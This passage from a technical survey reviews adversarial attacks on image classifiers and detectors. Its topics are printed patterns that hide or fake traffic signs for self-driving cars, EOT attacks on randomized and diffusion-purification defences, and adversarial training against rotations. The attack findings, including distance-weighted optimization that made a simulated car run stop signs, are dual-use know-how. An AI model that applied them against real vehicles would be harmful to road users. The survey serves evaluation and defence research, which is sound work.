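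To check the renderings, they photographed 11 real signs in four scenes each, with and without a patch, which gave 44 pairs. They compared the patch's corner positions and pixel values. This is good evidence that the renderings look right, but it doesn't directly test whether a detector responds to them as it does to the photographs. *AdvScene* did compare success rates, and found that those measured with pasted patches can be too high or too low.

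### Why fooling single frames may not affect a car

A car's software usually combines many frames before it acts. A typical tracker starts following an object after the detector finds it in $H$ consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector misses it in $R$ consecutive frames. Baidu's Apollo driving software uses $H = 4$ and $R = 6$. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability $q$, it misses six given frames in a row with probability $q^6$, which is 1.6% when $q = 0.5$ and 89% when $q = 0.98$. An attack that hides a sign in half of all frames will therefore seldom make the tracker drop it.

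Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with stop signs. They printed full-size signs for five combinations of detector and attack, using RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. They filmed the signs from the driving lane at distances from 45 m to 4 m and measured the detection rate in nine distance bands, with at least 400 frames per band. They then ran a driving simulator in which the software randomly lost detections to match the measured rates, with ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

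The attacks succeeded in about 45% of cases on average, counting every missed sign as a success, but none made the car run a stop sign. With SIB against YOLOv3, for instance, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m. The car needs about 15 m to brake from 30 mph, so the tracker was still following the sign when the car had to start braking.

The 45% figure also overstates the attacks' effect on the detectors. The last column below shows the same calculation using the published detection rates for an ordinary sign.

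| Detector | Attack | Attacked sign missed | Ordinary sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

On average, the detectors missed the ordinary signs 36% of the time. YOLOv2 never detected an ordinary sign beyond 20 m, so the attack counted as fully successful in five of the nine bands where YOLOv2 missed the sign even without it. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

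The simulation may also understate the danger because it drops detections independently, which makes long series of misses rarer. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames because neighbouring frames look alike, and a long series of misses makes a tracker drop a sign. The result also depends on the tracker and the strength of the brakes. When Wang and colleagues varied these, the FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18% of simulation runs at 35 mph.

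Wang and colleagues then changed the distribution of sign sizes used in the optimization. Earlier attacks had sampled apparent sizes uniformly, which gives too much weight to close views. The new distribution gave each size $s$ a probability proportional to $1/s^2$, which matches a car moving at constant speed. It left out distances too short for the car to stop and distances too long for the detector to find an ordinary sign.

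With both the new sizes and the new range, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70% over six combinations of attack and speed in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. One of the six also included a smoothness penalty, and its rate reached only 10%. The new sizes alone gave 20%, and the new range alone gave 28%. The original attacks had therefore failed partly because they were optimized for the wrong distances, and EOT with a better distribution could make the simulated car run the sign.

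### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed sign-hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they made the patterns against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and relied on them transferring to the cars. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The other two both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car and worked in all three runs. All the cars recognized the ordinary signs in every run.

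Wang and colleagues write that they couldn't calculate significance for single combinations because the three runs always gave the same result. Three failures in three runs still give a weak bound, since they are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate of up to 63%.

They also found that three of the four cars remember signs. After seeing a sign for one second, these cars still displayed it correctly a minute after someone had hidden it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could memorize it. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once. If the approach consists of $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $f_j$, independently of the others, then

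$$P(\text{hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{appears}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments, it hides a sign at all five 3% of the time and makes one appear at least once 97% of the time. Using measured success rates for RP2 at different distances, Wang and colleagues calculated that an average of 56.8% per frame corresponds to 6.6% for a whole approach. Assuming independence probably makes this figure too low, as it does for trackers.

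Memory of stop signs can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. None of the six attacks fooled the one car without this memory, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Poor transfer to unknown networks is the most likely other reason.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests of attacks that make cars recognize a false sign. Researchers drove commercial cars past the altered signs ten times per scenario, and a false speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs overall. They moved the car away after each run to clear its memory, so that one success couldn't carry over into the next. The high rate fits the formula for appearing signs, but this attack also used a different method, so it can't be compared cleanly with hiding attacks.

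### Three physical studies from 2026

To find out how much EOT contributes to an attack, researchers have to remove the averaging over views and keep everything else the same. Only one of three recent physical studies did this.

| Study | Physical test | Success in simulation | Physical success | Tested without averaging over views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, March | Printed objects near a robot arm | 72–76% | 50–73% | No |
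| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, May | Patterned model car | 77–82% | 66–73% | No |
| *VIPA*, November | Patterns projected onto objects | – | 75% untargeted, 32% targeted | Yes |

Each physical success rate that Lee and colleagues report comes from 30 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval is about 33% to 67% for the lowest rate and 56% to 86% for the highest. Success was lower when a monitor cast changing light on the scene, at 37% in one setting and 33% in the other. In simulation, they compared the textured object with a flat patch optimized in the same way. Within 10° of head-on, the object attracted the robot in 78% of runs and the patch in 73%. Beyond 70°, the object succeeded in 34% and the patch in 11%. Both used EOT, so the comparison isolates the benefit of a solid shape. They also compared orders of sampling views. Starting with distant views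 and moving closer gave 80% success, uniform sampling 74%, and starting close 67%, but all three averaged over many views.

For *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a team at Harbin Institute of Technology covered a 1:18 scale model car with patterned film. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. In simulation, they optimized the pattern at 60 locations and tested it at 20 others with new backgrounds. The success rate was about ten percentage points lower on the physical car than in simulation, which they attribute to differences between the simulated and real scenes. They don't report how many photographs they took, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. They also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, though never without the averaging over views. Removing the loss on the detector's output, for example,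 reduced success against the detectors used in the optimization from 77% to 41%.

Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, shone faint patterns onto objects with a projector. They photographed each scene from 18 positions to build a renderer, and averaged the attacker's loss over all 18 at every step. They then projected the pattern and photographed the scene from 20 new positions, using three classifiers. To isolate the effect of averaging, they varied the number of optimization views in three further scenes:

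| Views in the optimization | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

This is strong evidence that averaging over views helps on real objects. The average colour change also grew by 12% to 14% between one view and 18, so part of the gain may come from slightly stronger patterns. The optimizer used the same 18 positions throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of adding views but not the effect of EOT's fresh random draws. Success was still rising at 18 views, which suggests that more views would have helped.

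The scenes also made a large difference. In the five scenes of the main experiment, the same method with 18 views reached only 74.9% untargeted and 32.0% targeted. Each of the three further scenes gave 60 classifications per setting (20 views times three classifiers), but having only three scenes limits how far the results generalize.

### Common faults in published results

Readers can spot many errors from the numbers alone. For example, Lee and colleagues report a 50.33% success rate under dim light. Their other lighting figures are all consistent with 30 trials, for which the nearest possible rates are 50% and 53.33%, so this one is probably a typo.

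| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Testing on the draws used for optimization | Success close to 100%, with no mention of new draws or scenes |
| No control | A success rate that is simply 100% minus the accuracy or detection rate |
| Counting views in which the model fails anyway | Near-perfect success at the longest distances or in the dark |
| Treating frames as independent trials | Thousands of frames from a few drives, scenes or printed objects |
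| Picking the best result | "Up to" before the success rate, or one printed object from an unstated number of attempts |
| Presenting an average as a guarantee | "At every angle" next to a rate below 100% |
| Comparing methods on unequal terms | Different budgets, patch sizes or numbers of passes through the network |
| Leaving the distribution undefined | "We used EOT", without ranges |
| Wrong arithmetic or unreported exclusions | A percentage that no whole number of trials could produce |

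## Evaluating defences that transform their input at random

Some defences randomly resize, crop, blur or add noise to each input before the model classifies it, in the hope that a perturbation tuned to one exact version of the input will stop working. An attacker who knows the defence can use EOT to average over these transformations, just as someone attacking a stop sign averages over camera positions. The defence's code specifies the distribution of transformations, so a tester doesn't need to guess it and can't choose a different one.

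Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) showed in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* why attacks used to test a defence must take it into account. Transforming the input made segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, much more robust to attacks that ignored the transformation, but only marginally more robust to attacks that accounted for it.

The usual assumption is that the attacker knows the distribution $T$ but not which transformation the defence will draw next. Since the answer can change from one run to the next, *Stochastic Security* recommends judging the defence by its average output,

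$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right],$$

which is not random. In practice, both sides estimate this average from a limited number of draws.

### Three defences from 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that the machine learning conference ICLR had accepted in 2018. Seven of them appeared robust because they deprived attackers of useful gradients. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Three of the seven relied on randomness, and EOT was the remedy for those:

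| Defence | What it randomizes | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Size and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Cropping, or rebuilding the image from random pixels or patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | Which of the network's neurons are switched off | Single-step attacks only | 0% |

Xie and colleagues had tried to attack their own defence with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, but the attack overfitted to that set, much as Athalye and Sutskever's attack with five fixed zoom levels did. Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Their defence has 32 image sizes and can place the image anywhere in the padded frame, which gives 12,528 patterns. Averaging over all of them at every step would be slow, but EOT needs only a sample. It reached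 the chosen target class on every image, even when an attack counted as successful only if the defence was wrong ten times out of ten. A perturbation has to work on about 93% of draws to pass that test half the time.

Guo and colleagues credited their result to the attacker not knowing the random draws, but an attacker using EOT doesn't need to know them. Some of the defence's transformations have no usable gradient, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner combined EOT with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which applies the real transformation in the forward pass but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute.

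"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists signs that a defence is hiding its gradients instead of resisting attack. A single-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or an attack that doesn't use gradients may do better than one that does. Random search may find adversarial examples that gradient descent missed. If an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget still fails on some images, something is wrong with the attack, since it could replace the whole picture.

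### Gradient accuracy and BaRT

Defenders responded by adding more randomness, as in Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues published in 2019. BaRT applies a random selection of transformations to each image in random order. They reported accuracy under attack 24 times higher than that of earlier defences. They tested BaRT with an attack that used BPDA, training small networks to approximate the transformations.

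Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, because the original code and model were not public, and attacked it with four-tenths as many steps as a typical 100-step test. They used EOT throughout and changed only how they computed the gradient:

| Gradient through the transformations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% |
| Trained imitations for most transformations | 52.32% |
| Each transformation treated as if it did nothing | 36.49% |
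| Exact where available, imitations elsewhere | 25.24% |

More than half of the accuracy that survived the first attack was therefore due to poor gradients. The imitation networks again did worse than no imitation. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that, besides having limited reach across the image, the networks did badly because they had trained on untouched images but received partly transformed ones during the attack. BaRT also chains several transformations, so one bad imitation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

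### From 70.79% to 6.34%

Gradients can be noisy even when they are exact. To test this separately, Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence entirely from transformations with usable gradients. They used an automated search to find the strength and frequency of each transformation that best withstood their own new attack. They then compared attacks on photographs from CIFAR-10 and from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images.

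| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| Standard EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| The new attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, a tester using standard EOT would have concluded that the defence worked well. The new attack also averages over random transformations, but it uses a different loss, gradient and optimizer.

Standard EOT averages the loss over random draws. This defence averages the predicted probabilities and then picks a class, so a single draw with a near-zero probability for the true class can raise the average loss while the defence still picks that class. The new attack averages the logits and maximizes the highest wrong-class average minus the true-class average. Draws then contribute more equally to the gradient, whereas the ordinary loss gives more weight to draws in which the classifier already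 fails.

**Variance.** For a smooth, convex problem, the error after $K$ steps shrinks roughly like

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient. In the second term, halving the noise is worth four times as many steps. Neural networks aren't convex, but the pattern held in the experiments: standard EOT had the noisiest gradients and was the weakest of the four combinations of loss and averaging that they compared. The new attack reduced the noise further by giving less weight to gradients that pass through the network's main layers and more to those that pass through its shortcut connections.

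Changing only the optimizer, to the one that combines several momentum values, slowly reduced accuracy from about 70% to 23%. The new loss and gradient, without momentum, reduced it to 51%. Reaching 6% required all three changes, and the attack still took over a thousand steps to level off.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, standard EOT came within four points of the new attack, so EOT results can't be corrected by a fixed amount. A successful attack proves that a defence is weak, but a failed one may only mean that the gradients were too noisy for that loss and optimizer. The tuned defence also did worse than a much simpler alternative, an adversarially trained network without randomness, which kept 37.10% accuracy at the same budget on Imagenette.

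### Attacks that stop too early

AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, did badly in both columns of the table. It normally stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, which saves time on an ordinary network, but a random defence may make that mistake only because of an unlucky random draw. AutoAttack's special mode for random models was weaker than its standard mode on Imagenette, leaving 88.62% accuracy. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites earlier cases where the special mode was also weaker.

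Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, showed that random noise can undo an attack that stops early. They added the noise to finished adversarial images before giving them to an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy rose from 0.04% to 84.37% for an attack that looks for the smallest possible perturbation, but stayed at 0% for PGD, which keeps increasing the loss until it has used all its steps. Testing only the first attack might therefore have made the noise look like an excellent defence.

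### When ordinary PGD does just as well

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether EOT had been necessary. They took five random defences that researchers had broken with EOT and repeated the attacks with a single random draw per step. For some defences, they also used more steps or smaller ones.

| Defence | Gradients computed with EOT | Success | Gradients computed without EOT | Success |
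|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The attack that Xie and colleagues had considered impossible took 200 gradients per image. PGD with one random draw per step already averages over the defence's randomness, because the draw changes at each step, but EOT still helped when the randomness was large. Against a defence that adds strong Gaussian noise, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

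Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, also found EOT no stronger than PGD, this time on a defence that withstood the attacks. Their network adds noise to its internal features. Under six attacks, it was correct on 51.00% of CIFAR-10 images with the noise and 50.64% without it. Nearly all of the robustness must therefore come from training on adversarial examples, so it isn't surprising that averaging over the noise didn't help the attacker. They supported the result with attacks of 1,000 steps, repeated random starts and an attack that uses no gradients.

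Without such checks, a tie between EOT and PGD can mean either that the randomness barely affects the gradient or that both attacks are failing for the same reason. On Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defence, extra EOT samples did not improve the attack with the standard loss, but a better attack broke the defence almost completely.

Gao and colleagues also explain why a random defence tends to lose its effect once its owner makes it accurate. If a model gives the same answer under every transformation that the defence might draw, then adding the defence changes nothing, for ordinary images or adversarial ones. They illustrate this with a classifier of single numbers. One class centres on +1 and the other on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. If its standard deviation is also 1 and the attacker can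 move the input by 0.5, their formulas give:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random shift | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Random shift, threshold adjusted to match | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The random shift lowers the share of all inputs that the defence classifies correctly under attack. The surviving share in the last column rises only because the defence gets more inputs wrong before any attack. Reporting only the surviving share can therefore make a worse classifier look more robust.

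### Diffusion purification

The most demanding recent defences to evaluate are purifiers built from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The purifier adds noise to an incoming image to drown out any perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Each run uses new random noise. DiffPure (2022) is the standard example.

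An attacker has to compute gradients through the whole cleaning process. With 200 updates, 20 draws per update and 100 denoising steps per draw, one image takes 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion model. Storing every intermediate result for the gradient also takes more memory than most graphics processors have. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by computing the gradient with a numerical solver but makes the gradient less accurate.

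Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the solver's gradients with those of a cleaning process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. With PGD and 20 EOT samples, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. The accuracy of another purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Even with the better gradients, AutoAttack only reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 63.60%, so the choice of attack also mattered.

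Exact gradients are possible through checkpointing, in which the attacker saves only the image and the noise at each step and recomputes the rest on the way back. *ADBM* (2024) used them to measure DiffPure at 42% to 49%, depending on how much noise the purifier added. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, provide the cleanest comparison, because they used 20 EOT samples with both kinds of gradient:

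| Purifier | No attack | BPDA with EOT | Exact gradients with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| A second diffusion purifier | 91% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based purifier | 85% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

BPDA usually computes gradients as if a purifier returned its input unchanged, and averaging 20 such gradients doesn't correct the error. The energy-based purifier comes from *Stochastic Security*, a paper Hill co-wrote, which reported 54.9% under BPDA. Exact gradients had been impractical because the defence runs 1,500 cleaning steps, and ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory after 150. Checkpointing kept memory use constant but took about twice as long per step. Du and colleagues had to retrain the energy-based model with smoother internal functions, so the 6.08% applies to a closely related version of the original defence.

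These results come from 510 images. DiffPure scored about 57% in a smaller experiment on 60 images, so using a small test set can change the result as much as using a different attack.

More samples and exact gradients may not be enough either. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all purifications can weaken an attack, because different purifications of the same image may call for conflicting changes. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications. The same conflict makes it harder to fool a classifier across a wide range of camera angles.

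### One draw, a vote or repeated attempts

The reported accuracy also depends on how many draws the tester uses to judge a finished adversarial image. Suppose a defence that uses a purifier misclassifies an image in 20% of draws. A single draw usually gives the right answer, and a vote over 50 draws almost always does. But if the defence uses one draw per query, an attacker who submits the image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

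Du and colleagues found that test results varied less with 50 random draws than with one. Using 50 draws raised DiffPure's measured accuracy under BPDA from 80.39% to 86.08%, because most draws were correct and averaging favoured the majority. It lowered the energy-based purifier's accuracy under exact gradients from 8.43% to 6.08%, because most of those draws were wrong.

Du and colleagues warn that recording a success the first time the defence fails on any random draw makes an attack look stronger than it is, which is the opposite of the error caused by weak gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) had reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and tested the finished images on 50 fresh draws, accuracy was 61.57%.

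The right way to count successes depends on how the defence will be used. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, criticize tests that purify each image only once, and they conclude that diffusion purification collapses once an attacker can resubmit an image. Voting over many purifications prevents most of these lucky successes, but each answer then takes more computation, and the result is close to an ordinary classifier without randomness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) removed the randomness from three defences, including DiffPure, and found them about as robust as before, so the randomness had mainly made them harder to test.

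Recent papers evaluate randomized defences in different ways. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on the images that AI agents receive. It defines separate scores for combining several random draws by vote, by mean score and by mean logit.

### Tests of new purifiers in 2026

The computation required still limits how researchers test new purifiers. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that attacking a purifier with only nine diffusion steps took two days on two A100 graphics processors. *NADD* (January 2026) used 20 EOT samples and up to 200 updates, but switched to the adjoint method where full gradients were infeasible. *PurSAMERE* (2026) relied on BPDA, with ten EOT samples in one of its tests. *TARO* (May 2026) used 20 samples but only 20 updates, and approximated the gradient through the cleaning process with a single step. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification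 with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) used BPDA because exact gradients would have required too much computation.

These tests can rank defences under one attack, provided the approximation is equally poor for all of them. They are much weaker evidence of how accurate each defence would be under a better attack. Du and colleagues tested DiffPure using two kinds of gradient with the same number of EOT samples, and the results differed by 44 percentage points.

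## Training models to withstand changes of view and lighting

Randomized defences change the input and can leave the classifier unchanged. A defender can instead train the classifier on transformed or perturbed images. The choice of images depends on what the attacker controls.

### Two threats and two training objectives

An ordinary photograph can fool a classifier without any perturbation if someone turns it to the wrong angle. Here the transformation itself is the attack. The attacker picks the most harmful $t$ from a set $S$ of allowed transformations, and the defender looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the resulting loss low:

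$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{t \in S} \; L(f_\theta(t(x)), y)\right].$$

In an EOT attack, the attacker controls the pixels but not the view. The matching training objective contains EOT's average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(f_\theta(t(x + \delta)), y)\right]\right].$$

Both are forms of adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model at every training step and trains it on the resulting examples. The first attack may require searching over only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, while the second requires setting every pixel. A model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to the other.

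### Ordinary pictures, turned and shifted

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied the first threat in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height (3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet). To find the worst case, they tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which made 775 versions of each image. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier labeled all 775 versions correctly.

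| Data | Training | Accuracy, untransformed | One random transformation | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random transformations | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Random transformations | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

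On CIFAR-10, training with random transformations almost eliminated errors on randomly transformed test images, but an attacker who could choose the transformation still fooled the classifier on over 40% of images.

Engstrom and colleagues also used gradient ascent to search for harmful rotations and shifts, with 200 steps per image. This attack was very weak, about as damaging as a single random transformation. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier kept 62.69% accuracy against it, and the ImageNet classifier kept 63.12%. Taking the worst of ten random transformations lowered accuracy to 20.13% on CIFAR-10 and 47.83% on ImageNet.

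The opposite happens with pixel perturbations, where Mądry and colleagues' runs from many starting points ended at similar losses. An optimizer adjusting 150,000 pixels can nearly always find a direction that raises the loss, while one adjusting three parameters has few directions to try. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift and found many separate peaks, most of them too low to cause an error. Gradient ascent therefore usually climbs the nearest peak and stops. For handwritten digits they also found large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled a classifier often didn't form one continuous range, so an image could be misread at one angle and read correctly at angles on either side.

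Having few parameters also makes exhaustive search affordable, since 775 passes through a network take little time.

Even the grid slightly overstates worst-case accuracy. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) used the same grid and then a finer one with 7,500 combinations. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a further one to three percentage points lower on the finer grid.

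### From random augmentation to invariance penalties

Random augmentation applies one random transformation to each training image. It requires the least computation of the training procedures, adding almost none. On ImageNet, it improved worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points, and accuracy on untransformed images fell by ten points.

Worst-of-$k$ training draws $k$ random transformations of each image, runs the network on all of them, and trains on the one with the highest loss. With $k = 10$, this took Engstrom and colleagues about six times as long as standard training. On average, the worst of ten draws is more harmful than about 91% of transformations, so the method only roughly approximates the true maximum loss. If only 1% of transformations fool the model on some image, ten draws miss them all about 90% of the time.

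On ImageNet, worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. It isn't clear why random augmentation harmed ordinary accuracy so much more, since both procedures drew from the same range. Engstrom and colleagues' best reported ImageNet result, 56%, also used a vote over several random transformations of each input at test time. Their models also became sensitive to how the software filled the empty corners of rotated images. Accuracy dropped significantly when the corners were black in training and filled with mirrored pixels in testing, or the other way round.

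A full grid search at every training step would multiply the training time by hundreds. Gradient search is fast enough to use instead, and it is useful in training even though it is a poor attack.

Yang and colleagues added a penalty for giving different outputs to different views of the same image. One version of their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{t \in S} L(f_\theta(t(x)), y) + \lambda \max_{t \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\, f_\theta(x)\big)\right].$$

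$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The ordinary loss trains the network only to pick the right class in each view. The penalty also trains it to keep its confidence and its ranking of the wrong classes the same across views, so it can learn from a pair of views even when it already classifies both correctly.

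They used the same ranges as Engstrom and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Training | CIFAR-10, untransformed | CIFAR-10, worst of 775 | SVHN, untransformed | SVHN, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random transformations | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Random, with penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% | 96.23% | 90.92% |
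| Worst of ten | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |
| Gradient search, five steps | 91.83% | 69.74% | 96.06% | 87.29% |
| Gradient search, with penalty | 89.98% | 78.93% | 96.14% | 92.42% |

The third row is the most useful for anyone with limited computing power. Training on one random transformation with the penalty gave slightly higher worst-case accuracy than training on the worst of ten without it. Raising $k$ from 10 to 20 added less than a percentage point for most versions of the penalty and roughly tripled the training time. The penalized networks also matched or beat networks with rotation built into their architecture, one of which had a worst-case accuracy of 71.64% on CIFAR-10.

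On CIFAR-10, training with gradient search worked better than training with worst-of-ten only when combined with a penalty. Gradient search may have helped because each search starts from a random transformation, so over tens of thousands of steps the training lowers many different local peaks in the loss, even though no single search finds the highest. As an attack, gradient search still made models look more robust than they were. It left one penalized CIFAR-10 model with 88.15% accuracy, while the grid left the same model with 77.72%.

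Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by worst-case accuracy on the test set, which slightly favours the penalized methods. But they found improvements over a wide range of $\lambda$, so this choice can't account for gains of 6 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

### Does robustness to rotation cost accuracy?

Yang and colleagues proved that making a model robust to these changes need not reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose the possible images divide into separate groups, each containing all the versions of one picture, and the correct label doesn't depend on which version the model receives. The best output for one version is then the best output for all of them. Giving the same output across each group therefore doesn't make the model less accurate on ordinary images, and an attacker can't make it perform worse by choosing a different version.

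The argument fails for small pixel perturbations because the ranges around different images overlap. An image halfway between a cat and a dog may lie within the perturbation budget of both, so no single output suits it. The argument also fails for rotations large enough to change an image's meaning, such as one that turns a 6 into a 9.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent every such function. The experiments only partly support it. With worst-of-ten training and the penalty, accuracy on untransformed images rose from 95.48% to 96.13% for house numbers, which already appear at varied angles, but fell from 92.11% to 90.41% for CIFAR-10. In practice, training also searches rotations of up to 30° either way from each picture, even when the picture is already tilted, so it covers some versions that would never occur.

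### EOT perturbations inside the training loop

Training against the second threat takes the most computation per image, because the defender has to run an EOT attack at every training step. Yao, Wang and colleagues did this in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), using crops instead of camera views. For CIFAR-10, they ran seven PGD steps over eight fixed 28-by-28-pixel crops of each 32-by-32 image, so finding one perturbation took 56 forward and backward passes, compared with seven in ordinary adversarial training. Their classifier also averaged its outputs over the same crops.

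Accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack was 54.4%, compared with 49.7% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Accuracy on clean images was almost the same (87.9% and 87.3%). The size of the gain is uncertain because other tables in the paper list the ordinary network at 47.3% or 47.4%, and the abstract gives the improvement as 3.7 points.

On handwritten digits, Yao and colleagues tested whether sharing one perturbation across all the crops mattered. Accuracy under attack was 95.7% with shared perturbations and 93.4% with a separate perturbation for each crop, which was close to the ordinary network's 93.2%. The benefit therefore came from averaging over transformations inside the attack rather than from showing the network more crops.

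This is encouraging for defence against ordinary pixel attacks, but it is weak evidence about printed objects, because the crops moved the picture by only a few pixels and the tests used the same fixed set as the training. Rotations of up to 4° also helped on CIFAR-10, but rotations of up to 30° had only a limited effect. For physical attacks, the nearest comparison is the detector in *REAP* trained on patched signs, which missed far more signs with two large patches than with one small one.

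A defender can also train against several kinds of attack at once. Wang and colleagues adapted their min-max weights for this, giving more weight to whichever kind the model handles worst.

### Learning which camera positions cause errors

The defender needs a 3D model of an object to search over camera positions, because rotating a flat photograph can't show the object's back. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) built a model of each object from about 100 pictures using a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that stores the colour and density at every point in space and can render new views.

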